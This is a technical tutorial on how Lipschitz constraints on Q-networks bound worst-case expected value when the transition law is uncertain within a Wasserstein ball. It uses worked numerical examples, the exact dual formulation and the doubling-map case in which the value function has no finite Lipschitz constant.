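# Lipschitz constraints on Q-networks as a bound on worst-case expected value under Wasserstein ambiguity

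## Reinforcement learning when the transition law is uncertain

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent takes a series of actions and learns from the rewards that follow. To rank its actions, the agent needs an estimate of where each one leads, based on past data or a simulator. When the real environment differs from the estimate, an action that looked good can turn out badly. One way to limit the loss is to keep the agent's value estimates from changing too steeply between similar situations. If value changes by at most L, the Lipschitz constant, per unit of distance between situations, and the real environment is within a Wasserstein distance ε of the estimated one, expected value can fall by at most ε times L. Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

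### Markov decision processes and the Q-function

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a transition law P. P gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action, not on earlier history, which is what "Markov" means. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the goal is to find one that maximizes the expected return. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

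*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses a three-state example small enough to solve by hand. From a starting state s0, the agent moves to either a good state G or a bad state B, then returns to s0 on the next step. Leaving G gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. Action a1 leads to G with probability p and to B with probability 1 − p. Action a2 swaps the two probabilities.

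The value V of a state is the expected return from there. If p = 0.8, γ = 0.9 and the agent always chooses a1, then V(G) = 1 + 0.9 V(s0), V(B) = 0.9 V(s0), and V(s0) = 0.9 × (0.8 V(G) + 0.2 V(B)). Solving these equations gives V(s0) = 0.72 / 0.19 ≈ 3.79, V(G) ≈ 4.41 and V(B) ≈ 3.41.

The Q-function answers a slightly different question: what is the expected return of taking a particular action now and following the policy afterwards? In s0 it is 3.79 for a1 and 0.9 × (0.2 × 4.41 + 0.8 × 3.41) ≈ 3.25 for a2, so a1 is the better choice. For the best possible policy the Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation,

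Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ],

where r is the reward, the expectation runs over next states s′ drawn from P, and the maximum runs over the next action a′. The right-hand side also works as an update rule. Put in any guess, and out comes a better one, because the update is a contraction: two guesses that differ by at most D before the update differ by at most γD after it. Repeating it therefore leads to the one true solution from any starting point. At γ = 0.9, 44 rounds cut the error a hundredfold.

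### Deep Q-learning

An agent that knew P could solve the Bellman equation directly. Q-learning does without P. The agent starts with a table of guesses, acts, and after each step nudges one entry towards what it has just observed:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where α is a step size. Suppose the table holds 3 for a1 in s0, and the agent takes a1 and arrives in G, whose best entry is 4.4. The bracket compares 0 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 3.96 with 3, and a step size of 0.1 moves the entry to 3.096. A single observed next state stands in for the expectation, and over many visits the samples average out to it. But they average out to the law of the environment that produced them, which is why plain Q-learning offers no protection against a different one.

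A table is no use when the state is a list of continuous readings, such as positions and speeds, since the agent almost never meets exactly the same state twice. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, the Q-network, which takes the state as input and outputs one number per action. The agent stores each step (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer and trains the network on random batches from it, because consecutive steps resemble each other too closely to make a good training sample. For each stored step the algorithm computes a training target,

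y = r + γ max Q⁻(s′, a′),

and adjusts the Q-network to shrink the squared gap between y and Q(s, a). Here Q⁻ is the target network, a copy of the Q-network whose weights stay frozen for a while before the algorithm refreshes them. Without the frozen copy, every adjustment to the network would shift its own target as well, and training could fail to settle.

### Why the transition law is only an estimate

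In the three-state example, an agent that knows nothing about p might try a1 ten times, reach G eight times, and estimate p = 0.8. If p is really 0.6, eight or more successes in ten tries still happen about one time in six. The agent then expects a return of 3.79 and gets 2.84, a quarter less. a1 is still the better action in this case, but if conditions later change so that p drops to 0.4, always choosing a1 earns 1.89, while a2 would earn 2.84.

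Small samples are only one source of error in the nominal (estimated) transition law. The nominal law may come from a simulator that simplifies the physics, or from what *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) describes as a factory-set approximation, and the real law may drift over time. The agent may also be deployed in a different environment from the one that produced its training data, the case that motivates *DR-SAC* (2025). More data from the old environment would not reduce this mismatch.

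Optimization makes this worse, because an agent that picks the policy with the highest estimated return tends to pick one whose return is overestimated. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, list the names different fields have given this effect, including the optimizer's curse and overfitting.

The robust approach is to plan for a set of plausible transition laws, called the ambiguity set, and judge each policy by its lowest expected return under any law in the set. Grand-Clément illustrates this with a simple set in which every transition probability lies within a fixed margin of its estimate. A common way to picture the calculation is as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an imaginary adversary picks the law in the set that minimizes that policy's expected return.

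### Wasserstein distance and the Wasserstein ball

The set of plausible transition laws depends on how one measures the distance between two distributions. For the Wasserstein distance W1, each distribution is like a pile of sand with total mass 1. A transport plan specifies how much sand moves from each place to each other place to turn one pile into the other. W1 is the smallest total, over all plans, of the amounts moved times the distances they move. Because the total mass is 1, this is the average distance the sand moves under the best plan.

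Suppose the nominal distribution puts a robot's next position at the 0-metre mark with probability 0.8 and at the 10-metre mark with probability 0.2. Now consider two alternatives:

| Alternative distribution | Cheapest plan | W1 | Kullback-Leibler divergence from the nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m with 0.7, 10 m with 0.3 | move 0.1 of the mass by 10 m | 1.0 m | 0.028 |
| 0 m with 0.8, 12 m with 0.2 | move 0.2 of the mass by 2 m | 0.4 m | infinite |

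A Wasserstein ball of radius ε contains every distribution within W1 distance ε of the nominal one. With ε = 0.5 metres, it includes the alternative that ends at 12 metres and excludes the one that shifts probability across 10 metres.

The last column shows the main alternative measure, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcome and ignores how far apart outcomes lie. If the nominal distribution gives an outcome probability zero and the alternative does not, the divergence is infinite. A KL ball of any finite radius therefore contains only distributions on outcomes that the nominal distribution already allows. This may do no harm in a game with a dozen board positions, but it makes the KL ball nearly unusable in a continuous state space, because the data cover a finite number of points and the next real observation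 will almost surely differ from all of them. The true continuous law then lies outside the KL ball around the data, however large the radius.

Wang and Blanchet (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control* that in the extreme case, where a nominal model predicts a single next state with certainty, the KL ball around it contains only that prediction. The robust calculation is then the same as the ordinary one.

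There is a way around this. The divergence is not symmetric, and Kuhn and colleagues note that swapping its two arguments gives a different ball, the likelihood ball, which does admit new outcomes. But it still has no notion of near and far, so a little probability at 12 metres costs the same as a little probability at 12 kilometres. W1 charges for the distance. It also has the statistical property one would want: as the number of independent samples grows, the W1 distance between the data and the true law shrinks to zero. (Choosing ε for a given amount of data is a separate problem, and a practical one.)

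The drawback of Wasserstein ambiguity is that someone has to choose a meaningful distance between states. For example, two positions five centimetres apart are similar on a flat floor but very different at the top of a staircase.

### The robust Bellman operator

A worst case over next states fits naturally into the Bellman equation. For each state and action, replace the expectation under the nominal distribution with the worst-case expectation over the ball around it. In the form that Wang and Blanchet use, the robust Bellman operator turns a value function V into

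(TV)(s) = max over a of [ inf over P of E[ r + γ V(s′) ] ],

where P ranges over all distributions within ε of the nominal next-state distribution for s and a. With ε = 0 this is the ordinary update. The corresponding Q-function, as *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes it for rewards that depend only on s and a, is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ inf over P of E[ V(s′) ].

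The infimum is hard to compute because it requires a search over infinitely many distributions, and a learning algorithm would have to repeat that search for every transition it draws from the replay buffer. Subtracting ε times L from the nominal expectation replaces the search with one multiplication.

Values here are rewards, so the worst case is an infimum and a safe bound must lie below it. Kuhn and colleagues, like much of the optimization literature, use losses, so the worst case is a supremum and the same argument gives an upper bound, the nominal loss plus ε times L. Negating every value turns one statement into the other.

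The operator also implicitly assumes that the adversary chooses P separately for each state-action pair. This assumption, called (s,a)-rectangularity, is built in by giving each pair its own ball. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) credits Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) with the first efficient robust Bellman operators for this case.

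The three-state example shows the effect of the assumption. Suppose p is either 0 or 1 and the agent does not know which. The same p governs both actions, so one of them always leads to G. An agent that must follow the same rule at every visit does best by flipping a coin in s0, which earns 2.37 at γ = 0.9. An agent with memory can earn 4.29 whichever value p has. As Grand-Clément shows, it flips a coin once to choose an action, sees whether that action leads to G, and from then on knows which action is good.

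If the set is made rectangular, the adversary may use p = 0 for a1 and p = 1 for a2, a combination the original problem does not allow. Both actions then lead to B forever, and the worst-case return is 0.

Without the rectangularity assumption, the step-by-step calculation can give the wrong answer. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) notes that for a general ambiguity set the operator still has a unique solution, but it need not equal the robust value. Any error makes the solution too low, since giving the adversary more freedom can only lower the worst case. In the example, 0 is a valid but useless lower bound on 4.29. A milder assumption, s-rectangularity, lets the adversary choose separately for each state but links its choices for the actions within a state. In the example, its operator gives 2.37, the value of the coin-flipping policy.

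### The Lipschitz constant

A function f has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y)

holds for every pair of points x and y, where d is the distance between them. On a one-dimensional graph this has a simple picture. Pick any point on the curve and draw two straight lines through it, one rising with slope L and one falling with slope L. To the left and to the right, the curve never leaves the wedge between the lines.

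A function with a corner can have a finite Lipschitz constant. The absolute value |x|, for example, has a corner at zero and a constant of 1. A function with a jump has no finite constant, and neither do some continuous functions. The square root of x is continuous between 0 and 1, but the line from the origin to the curve has slope 10 at x = 0.01 and slope 100 at x = 0.0001, and the slope grows without bound as x approaches 0.

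For a Q-network, the Lipschitz constant is measured with respect to the distance between states. If Q(s, a) has a Lipschitz constant of at most L for every action a, then so does the state value V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) that appears in the robust update. This is because the maximum of several numbers cannot change by more than the one that changes most.

L is only meaningful with its units. A value function that changes by 3 per metre changes by 0.03 per centimetre. A radius of 0.5 metres is 50 centimetres, so the product εL is 1.5 in either unit, as long as ε and L use the same one. When a state combines metres with metres per second, someone has to decide what difference in speed counts as much as one metre, and both ε and L depend on that decision.

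The Lipschitz constant also depends on the norm, the rule for combining several coordinates into one distance. For example, f(x, y) = x + y has a constant of √2 ≈ 1.41 under Euclidean distance, 1 if distance is the sum of the absolute coordinate changes, and 2 if distance is the largest absolute coordinate change. Multiplying the Euclidean constant by a radius of 1 measured in the largest-change norm gives an invalid bound of 1.41, because f can change by 2 within that radius.

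### Uncertain transitions and false observations

Lipschitz constants also appear in work on a different threat, tampering with the agent's observations. In that setting, the environment behaves as expected, but the agent acts on a false reading s̃ instead of the true state s. For a robot, a position sensor that is off by half a metre causes this kind of error, whereas unexpected ice on the floor changes the transitions themselves.

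A small Lipschitz constant L helps with both observation error and uncertainty in the transition law, so the two guarantees are easy to confuse. If the observed state is off by at most η, each Q-value changes by at most Lη, so the agent keeps its preferred action whenever that action's Q-value exceeds the next highest by more than 2Lη. This guarantee concerns which action the agent chooses, whereas the Wasserstein argument holds the action fixed and bounds the expected value of the next state.

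The budgets also differ, because an observation attack usually has a limit on the error in each reading, whereas W1 limits the average distance that probability is moved. With ε = 0.5 m, the adversary may move 5 per cent of the probability by 10 metres and leave the rest in place. An agent that chooses the same actions despite a half-metre sensor error can still lose a great deal on ice. Conversely, a good lower bound on its value under changed dynamics doesn't cover sensor error, because the bound assumes that the agent observes its position correctly.

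## How a Lipschitz constant bounds the worst case: a one-dimensional example

Write v for the value of the next state and P̂ for the nominal distribution. If v has Lipschitz constant L, then every distribution P in the Wasserstein ball of radius ε around P̂ satisfies

E_P[v] ≥ E_P̂[v] − εL.

The worst-case expectation therefore obeys the same bound. *A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves it in this form for a fleet of electric taxis with uncertain ride demand and travel times across a city. Kuhn and colleagues prove the corresponding upper bound on worst-case expected loss in their Proposition 8.5. They require only that the distance comes from a norm, that L and W1 use the same norm, and that |v| has a finite average under P̂. The function v may have any shape, and P̂ may be a continuous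 distribution or one built from a few data points.

### Two short proofs

The usual proof rests on Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, which is a second way of computing W1. Instead of searching over transport plans, one searches over test functions f with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and takes the largest difference between their averages:

W1(P̂, P) = sup over f of ( E_P̂[f] − E_P[f] ).

The robot from the previous section has a nominal position of 0 metres with probability 0.8 and 10 metres with probability 0.2. The test function f(y) = −y averages −2 under this distribution and −3 under the alternative, which has probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. These averages differ by 1.0, the same value that the optimal transport plan gave.

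The bound follows in one step. Dividing v by L gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so v/L is an admissible test function, and

E_P̂[v/L] − E_P[v/L] ≤ W1(P̂, P) ≤ ε.

Multiplying by L and rearranging gives the result. (If L = 0, v is constant and there is nothing to prove.)

The other proof needs no duality at all. Take the cheapest transport plan from P̂ to P and follow a single grain of probability from its nominal position z to its new position y. By the definition of L,

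v(y) ≥ v(z) − L d(z, y).

Averaging over all the grains turns the left side into E_P[v] and the first term on the right into E_P̂[v]. The average distance is W1(P̂, P), which is at most ε.

The example also shows why the bound can be loose. The bound is exact only if the adversary can move probability mass by the full average distance ε, and if the value falls at the full rate L everywhere along the path of any mass it moves.

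### A ramp between two plateaus

Suppose the next state is a position on a track from 0 to 10 metres. The value v is 0 up to the 4-metre mark, rises linearly to 1 at 6 metres, and stays at 1 after that. The ramp has slope 0.5, so L = 0.5 per metre. With ε = 0.4 metres, the Lipschitz penalty εL is 0.2, wherever the nominal mass is.

| Nominal position | Nominal value | Lipschitz bound | Exact worst case | Slack |
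|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m or 9 m, equally likely | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 9 m | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 2 m | 0 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

When half the mass is at 5 metres, in the middle of the ramp, and half is at 9 metres, the adversary can move the first half down by 0.8 metres to 4.2, where v is 0.1. The average distance moved is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which uses up the budget, and the expected value becomes 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55. The bound is exact here because all the mass that moved lost value at the maximum rate the Lipschitz constant allows.

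When all the mass is at 9 metres, moving all of it back by 0.4 metres doesn't change the expected value, since v is still 1 at 8.6. The adversary does better by moving a small share of the mass 5 metres, to the 4-metre mark. The budget of 0.4 is enough to move 0.4 / 5 = 0.08 of the mass that far, which lowers the expected value to 0.92. Over this route, v falls by an average of 0.2 per metre, compared with 0.5 on the ramp itself, because the first three metres are flat.

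The worst case here splits one nominal point into two, which is typical. Kuhn and colleagues credit Gao and Kleywegt (2023) with showing that, for a nominal distribution on N points, a worst-case distribution on at most N + 1 points exists if the adversary can reach the worst case, which it always can on a bounded track.

At 2 metres the agent already has the lowest possible value, and the penalty of 0.2 is pure slack.

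The bound can also become loose as the radius ε grows. In the case with mass at 5 and 9 metres, it is exact up to ε = 0.5, where the adversary can move all of the mass on the ramp to the bottom. Beyond that radius, the adversary can lower the expected value further only by moving mass the long way from 9 metres. At ε = 1.5 the bound is 0, while the exact worst case is 0.30.

### The exact dual

The hand calculation worked because the example has one dimension and two nominal points. In general the exact worst-case expectation comes from a dual problem with a single unknown, λ, which acts as a price per unit of distance:

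inf over P of E_P[v] = max over λ ≥ 0 of { E_P̂[ min over y of ( v(y) + λ d(z, y) ) ] − λε },

where z is the nominal next state, drawn from P̂, and y ranges over all states.

Half of this formula takes one line to prove. For any λ and any transport plan within the budget, add λ d(z, y) to the value of each grain and subtract it again:

E[v(y)] = E[ v(y) + λ d(z, y) ] − λ E[d(z, y)].

The first term on the right is at least its minimum over y, and the average distance in the second is at most ε, so every λ gives a lower bound. It is harder to prove that the best λ makes the bound exact. Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, state this result for a continuous v with values between 0 and B on a bounded state space, and note that it needs no Lipschitz constant. They also show that the search over λ can stop at B/ε. For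 larger λ, the expression in braces is negative, while λ = 0 gives the minimum of v, which is at least 0.

The Lipschitz bound is this same expression with λ fixed at L. At that price no move pays, because a grain can never lose more than L per unit of distance. The inner minimum is therefore v(z), and what remains is E_P̂[v] − εL. For the ramp, the expression in braces takes these values:

| λ | Mass at 5 m and 9 m | Mass at 9 m |
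|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | **0.92** |
| 0.5 (= L) | **0.55** | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | −1.25 | −1.00 |

The bold entries are the maxima, and they match the exact values found by hand. With mass at 9 metres, the optimal multiplier is 0.2, the average loss in value per metre when mass moves to the lower plateau. L is too large a multiplier here because the value does not fall at the full slope over the whole distance.

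The last row shows what happens when L is only an estimate. Kuhn and colleagues note that computing a Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for some simple convex functions (no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP). For a neural network, people therefore usually use a certified constant, which is proved to be at least as large as the true one. Any λ above L still gives a valid bound, but each unit of excess lowers the bound by ε. If the certified constant is 5, ten times the true value, the bound for the mass at 9 metres is 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1, which is valid but useless because v is never below 0. The same is true here of any constant above 2.5, which is the cap B/ε on the search for λ.

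The true constant can give an equally unhelpful bound. If the ramp instead rises from 0 to 1 between 4 and 4.001 metres, L is 1,000 and the bound for the mass at 9 metres is −399. The exact worst case remains 0.92 because the nearest place with value 0 is still 5 metres away.

This suggests an easy way to tighten the bound. The transport proof only ever compares v at a nominal point with v somewhere else, so L can be replaced by the steepest average fall from any nominal point, which for the mass at 9 metres is 0.2. The bound is then 0.92, which is exactly the worst-case expected value. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (Chu, Lin and Toh, 2024) proves its bound under a weakened Lipschitz property of this kind, with a constant that depends on the data set. However, a learning agent would need a new constant for each nominal distribution,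 whereas a global L works for all of them.

### Balls in higher-order Wasserstein distances

Some papers define the ball with the distance W_p for p greater than 1. W_p replaces the average distance with the p-th root of the average p-th power of the distance, again under the best transport plan. For p = 2, this is the root mean square distance, which gives more weight to long moves.

The same bound holds for a W_p ball of radius ε with p > 1. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a set of distances is never larger than the p-th root of their average p-th power (the root mean square when p = 2), so W1 ≤ W_p. Every distribution within W_p distance ε of P̂ is therefore also within W1 distance ε, and the worst case over the W_p ball can be no worse than the worst case over the W1 ball.

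The slack in the bound generally grows with p, however. Moving 0.08 of the mass by 5 metres gives an average distance of 0.4 metres but a root mean square distance of 1.41 metres. A W2 ball of radius 0.4 therefore excludes this move and lets the adversary move only 0.0064 of the mass that far. In the limit p = ∞, no part of the mass may move by more than ε, which is the kind of constraint that the previous section described for attacks on sensors.

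| Ball of radius 0.4 | Exact worst case, mass at 5 m and 9 m | Exact worst case, mass at 9 m |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| W2 | 0.61 | 0.994 |
| W∞ | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Lipschitz bound for all three | 0.55 | 0.80 |

When p > 1, v is smooth and ε is small, the slope of v at the nominal points gives a closer approximation to the worst case than the Lipschitz bound does. Gradient penalties use the same idea.

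Kuhn and colleagues extend the bound from expectations to risk measures, which give extra weight to bad outcomes. The penalty is then also multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of the risk measure. For an agent judged by the average of its worst tenth of outcomes, that constant is 10 under W1, so the penalty is 10εL.

### When the bound is tight

Proposition 8.5 is only an inequality. Kuhn and colleagues show that it becomes an equality if the loss is convex and the state space is all of d-dimensional space. In terms of rewards, a convex loss means that v is concave, so it never becomes less steep as it falls.

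To see why this is enough, remove the lower plateau from the example and let the ramp continue downwards forever, on a track without ends. The function still has L = 0.5, and it is now concave. With all the mass at 9 metres, the adversary can move a share q of it by 0.4/q metres:

| Share moved | Distance | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 5 m | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 40 m | 0.815 |
| 0.001 | 400 m | 0.8015 |

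The three flat metres at the start matter less as the trip gets longer. The expected value approaches the bound of 0.80 without reaching it, so no single distribution is the worst. The general proof uses the same construction, moving a vanishing share of the mass ever farther in the direction of steepest descent.

Both conditions contribute to the slack of 0.12. If the track ends at 0 metres but the ramp still runs down to that point, the longest possible trip is 9 metres and the worst case is 0.867. Restoring the lower plateau raises the worst case to 0.92. The end of the track therefore accounts for 0.067 of the slack and the plateau for the other 0.053.

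In reinforcement learning, at least one of the conditions nearly always fails. If rewards lie between 0 and some maximum, discounted returns lie between 0 and that maximum divided by 1 − γ. A concave function on the whole space that is bounded below must be constant, so with bounded rewards the equality theorem covers only constant value functions. The bound can still be exact, as it was for the mass at 5 and 9 metres, but only because enough nominal mass happened to lie on the steepest part of the function and the radius was small enough to keep it there.

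How large can the slack get when v is not concave? Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, answer this with the concave envelope v̄, the lowest concave function that lies nowhere below v. Writing L̄ for its Lipschitz constant, their result in reward form is

slack ≤ ε(L − L̄) + E_P̂[ v̄ − v ],

and the slack is never more than εL in any case. If v is concave, v̄ and v coincide and the right-hand side is 0.

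The formula is useful for functions that are nearly concave. Cutting a fine zigzag, 0.01 deep with sides of slope 2, into the endless ramp hardly changes the envelope, so L̄ is still 0.5, but L rises to 2.5. The formula then allows a slack of up to 0.4 × 2 + 0.01 = 0.81, and the actual slack is nearly that large. Because v changes by at most 0.01, the exact worst case also moves by at most 0.01 and stays close to 0.80, while the Lipschitz bound drops from 0.80 to about 0. Ripples too small to affect any decision can therefore make the bound very loose, which is a concern for a trained network that nobody has checked for them.

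When v is bounded on all of space, the envelope is flat, so L̄ is 0 and the formula allows a slack of the full εL. Cranko and colleagues show that the largest slack their formula allows does occur when all the nominal mass is already at the worst point, like the mass at 2 metres in the example.

They also ran a simulation in which the slack was small. They generated 100 random functions, each a weighted sum of 100 Gaussian bumps centred on images of handwritten digits. For each function, they compared the Lipschitz-penalized loss with the loss under an attack that could shift every image by a limited distance. The two losses were close for all 100 functions. Since such an attack is weaker than a W1 adversary with the same radius, the slack in the W1 bound must have been smaller still. But the design probably helped, because the width of the bumps was the median distance between images. A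 Gaussian bump is steepest one width from its centre, so a typical image sat where the function changes fastest, as in the 5-metre case.

### From one step to the agent's decisions

So far the bound covers a single step. Over a whole episode the adversary acts at every step, and the losses add up. Let V be the value function of a policy under the nominal law, with Lipschitz constant L, and let D be the largest gap between V and the policy's robust value at any state. One step of bad luck costs at most εL, and afterwards the agent is at most D worse off than V predicts, so D ≤ γ(εL + D). Solving for D gives

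D ≤ γεL / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9 the factor is 9, so a penalty of 0.2 per step becomes a possible loss of 1.8, more than the range of v in the example.

If ε and L are the same for every state and action, the robust Bellman update with the Lipschitz penalty subtracts the same amount, γεL, from every Q-value. This lowers the agent's estimate of its return but doesn't change which action is best, so the agent chooses the same policy as it would without the penalty.

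The exact worst case does change decisions. Suppose action a leads to 9 metres, and action b leads to 6 metres, right at the top of the ramp, and pays an extra 0.05 immediately. With γ = 0.9:

| | Action a (9 m) | Action b (6 m) | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.90 | 0.95 | b |
| Lipschitz bound | 0.72 | 0.77 | b |
| Exact worst case | 0.83 | 0.77 | a |

The bound for b is exact, but the bound for a is too pessimistic, by just enough that comparing the two bounds doesn't show that a is the safer choice. The penalty can affect behaviour only if it varies between actions or if training can lower L.

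### Robustness as regularization

Lowering L during training is a form of regularization, the standard remedy for overfitting, which adds a penalty to the training loss to favor simpler functions. For losses, the Lipschitz bound has this form, with the average loss on the data as the training loss and ε times the Lipschitz constant of the loss as the penalty. The penalty weight ε, which practitioners usually tune by trial and error, is the radius of the Wasserstein ball, in the same units as the distance between data points.

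For linear models the match is exact. A linear model predicts a number b as a weighted sum of inputs x with weights β. If the loss is the absolute error, it is convex in x, so the equality theorem applies when x may lie anywhere in space. The Lipschitz constant depends only on β and the choice of distance. If the distance between two inputs is their largest coordinate change, the constant is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and the penalty is that of the Lasso, a widely used method that drives many weights to zero. Under Euclidean distance, the constant is the Euclidean length of β. The function x + y from the previous section, with constants 2 and √2, is an example with both weights equal to 1.

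Kuhn and colleagues credit Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2018) with discovering the connection between Wasserstein robustness and Lipschitz regularization, and cite Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and co-authors (2015, 2019) for using it to explain penalties already common in statistics and machine learning. According to the comparison by Chu and colleagues, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also proved the exact dual for distances that come from a norm and losses that are the maximum of several concave functions. Blanchet and Murthy (2019) extended it to much more general transport costs and to any upper semicontinuous loss, which may jump but takes the higher value at each jump. Gao and Kleywegt (2023) covered measurable losses, which include practically any function one could write down, although Blanchet and Murthy remarked that part of the proof tacitly assumes a locally compact space, as ordinary Euclidean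 space is. Cranko and colleagues later built on Blanchet and Murthy's dual, and Huang and colleagues on Gao and Kleywegt's.

Equality with the regularized objective always requires stronger conditions than the dual does. Chu and colleagues note that a Lipschitz condition alone is not enough, because a function that satisfies it with one constant also satisfies it with every larger one. Some authors also require a convex loss. Gao and co-authors (2022) instead require "tightness at infinity", which essentially means that the loss keeps growing at its full rate L over arbitrarily long distances, as the endless ramp does.

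A Q-network with bounded outputs meets neither condition unless it is constant, so only the inequality holds for it. Training it with the penalty εL improves a lower bound on its worst-case value. The penalty may also flatten the function in places where a steep slope would not lower the worst-case value over the ball, and the agent then loses accuracy there without becoming safer.

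## When the true value function has no Lipschitz constant: the doubling-map example

A penalty on L makes sense only if the function the Q-network should learn has a finite Lipschitz constant. Smooth rewards and dynamics don't guarantee one, because small differences between states can grow at every step. If they grow faster than the discount factor shrinks their importance, the value function can become infinitely steep.

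### The classical condition

Two constants describe how smooth a decision process is. For every action a and every pair of states x and y,

|r(x, a) − r(y, a)| ≤ L_r d(x, y) and W1(P(x, a), P(y, a)) ≤ L_P d(x, y),

where P(x, a) is the distribution of the next state. L_P measures how far a single step can pull neighbouring states apart. A valley that gathers rolling balls has L_P below 1, and a ridge that separates them has L_P above 1.

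Now run the Bellman update from a first guess of 0 everywhere. If the current guess has Lipschitz constant L_n, the one-step bound from the previous section says that the expected next value at x and at y differs by at most L_n L_P d(x, y). The rewards differ by at most L_r d(x, y), and taking the maximum over actions adds nothing. The next guess therefore satisfies

L_{n+1} ≤ L_r + γL_P L_n.

Starting from 0, this gives L_r, then L_r(1 + γL_P), then L_r(1 + γL_P + (γL_P)²), and so on. If γL_P is below 1, the series converges and the optimal value function has a constant of at most

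L_r / (1 − γL_P).

With L_r = 1 per metre and γ = 0.9:

| L_P | γL_P | Bound on L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 1.05 | 0.945 | 18.2 |
| 1.1 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 1.08 | none |

Near the threshold, the bound is very sensitive to L_P. Raising L_P from 1.05 to 1.1 multiplies the bound by more than five, so an estimate of L_P from data needs to be precise to give a usable L.

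Several groups worked out versions of this result. Hinderer (2005), in *Lipschitz Continuity of Value Functions in Markovian Decision Processes*, gave general tools for such proofs and measured changes in the transition law by the Kantorovich metric, another name for W1. Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010) traced the fact that the best action in one state is usually also the best in nearby states to the smoothness of the environment. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (2021) credits Gelada and co-authors (2019) with the result for the optimal Q-function. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved the formula for Q-functions under any update that combines the next Q-values without increasing their differences, such as the maximum or the average.

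The optimal policy's value function doesn't jump where the policy switches actions, because both actions have the same Q-value there. But a fixed policy that switches where the Q-values differ can have a jump in its value function even when L_r and L_P are small.

The condition γL_P < 1 is sufficient but not necessary for the value function to have a finite Lipschitz constant. Asadi and colleagues describe a robot on a grid with obstacles. If the robot tries to move up from two neighbouring cells and an obstacle blocks only one of the moves, the distance between the two positions grows from 1 to 2. Their smoothness constant L_P for this model is 2, so at γ = 0.9 the product γL_P is 1.8 and the condition gives no bound. Yet the value function on a finite grid always has a finite Lipschitz constant.

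In continuous spaces, the true Q-function can fail to be Lipschitz. *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (2023) argues that this happens in many typical domains, and proposes a weaker, coarser notion of smoothness that covers more of them. Possible causes include a reward of 1 inside a goal region and 0 outside, which has no finite L_r, and a ball that can bounce to either side when it hits the edge of a wall, which makes L_P infinite. The doubling map is more surprising because both of its constants are finite.

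### A Lipschitz reward with an infinitely steep value

Wang and Blanchet use a state x between 0 and 1, a single action and no randomness. Each step doubles x until it reaches 1, where it stays:

f(x) = min(2x, 1).

They pick an exponent α between 0 and 1, set γ = 2^(−α), and choose the reward

r(x) = x^α − γ f(x)^α.

For x up to 1/2 the two terms cancel and the reward is 0. Above 1/2 it is x^α − γ. The slope of x^α is unbounded only near 0, where the reward is flat, so r has a finite Lipschitz constant. The dynamics have L_P = 2.

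The value function must satisfy V(x) = r(x) + γV(f(x)). Substituting V(x) = x^α turns this into the definition of r, so x^α is the value function. At γ = 0.9, the discount factor of the earlier examples, α is about 0.152 and the reward has a constant of only 0.27. An agent at 1 earns 0.1 per step forever, worth 1 in total, and an agent that starts lower has to wait for it:

| Starting state x | Steps to reach 1 | V(x) | Average slope from 0 to x |
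|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/32 | 5 | 0.59 | 19 |
| 1/1,024 | 10 | 0.35 | 357 |
| 1/1,048,576 | 20 | 0.12 | 127,000 |

An agent at exactly 0 stays there and earns nothing. Halving the starting distance from 0 adds one step of waiting, which multiplies the value by 0.9 and the average slope from 0 by 1.8, so the slope has no upper limit. This happens because the Bellman equation composes the value function with dynamics that expand distances. Wang and Blanchet stress that randomness, multiple actions and an unbounded state space play no part.

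The function x^α is still continuous, and it satisfies a weaker condition named after Hölder,

|V(x) − V(y)| ≤ C d(x, y)^α,

here with C = 1. *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (2024) shows that value functions are Lipschitz, Hölder or a mix of the two, depending on how the Lipschitz constant of the system compares with the discount factor. It also gives an explicit limit on how fast the value can change, and proves that nobody can improve this limit for linear rewards.

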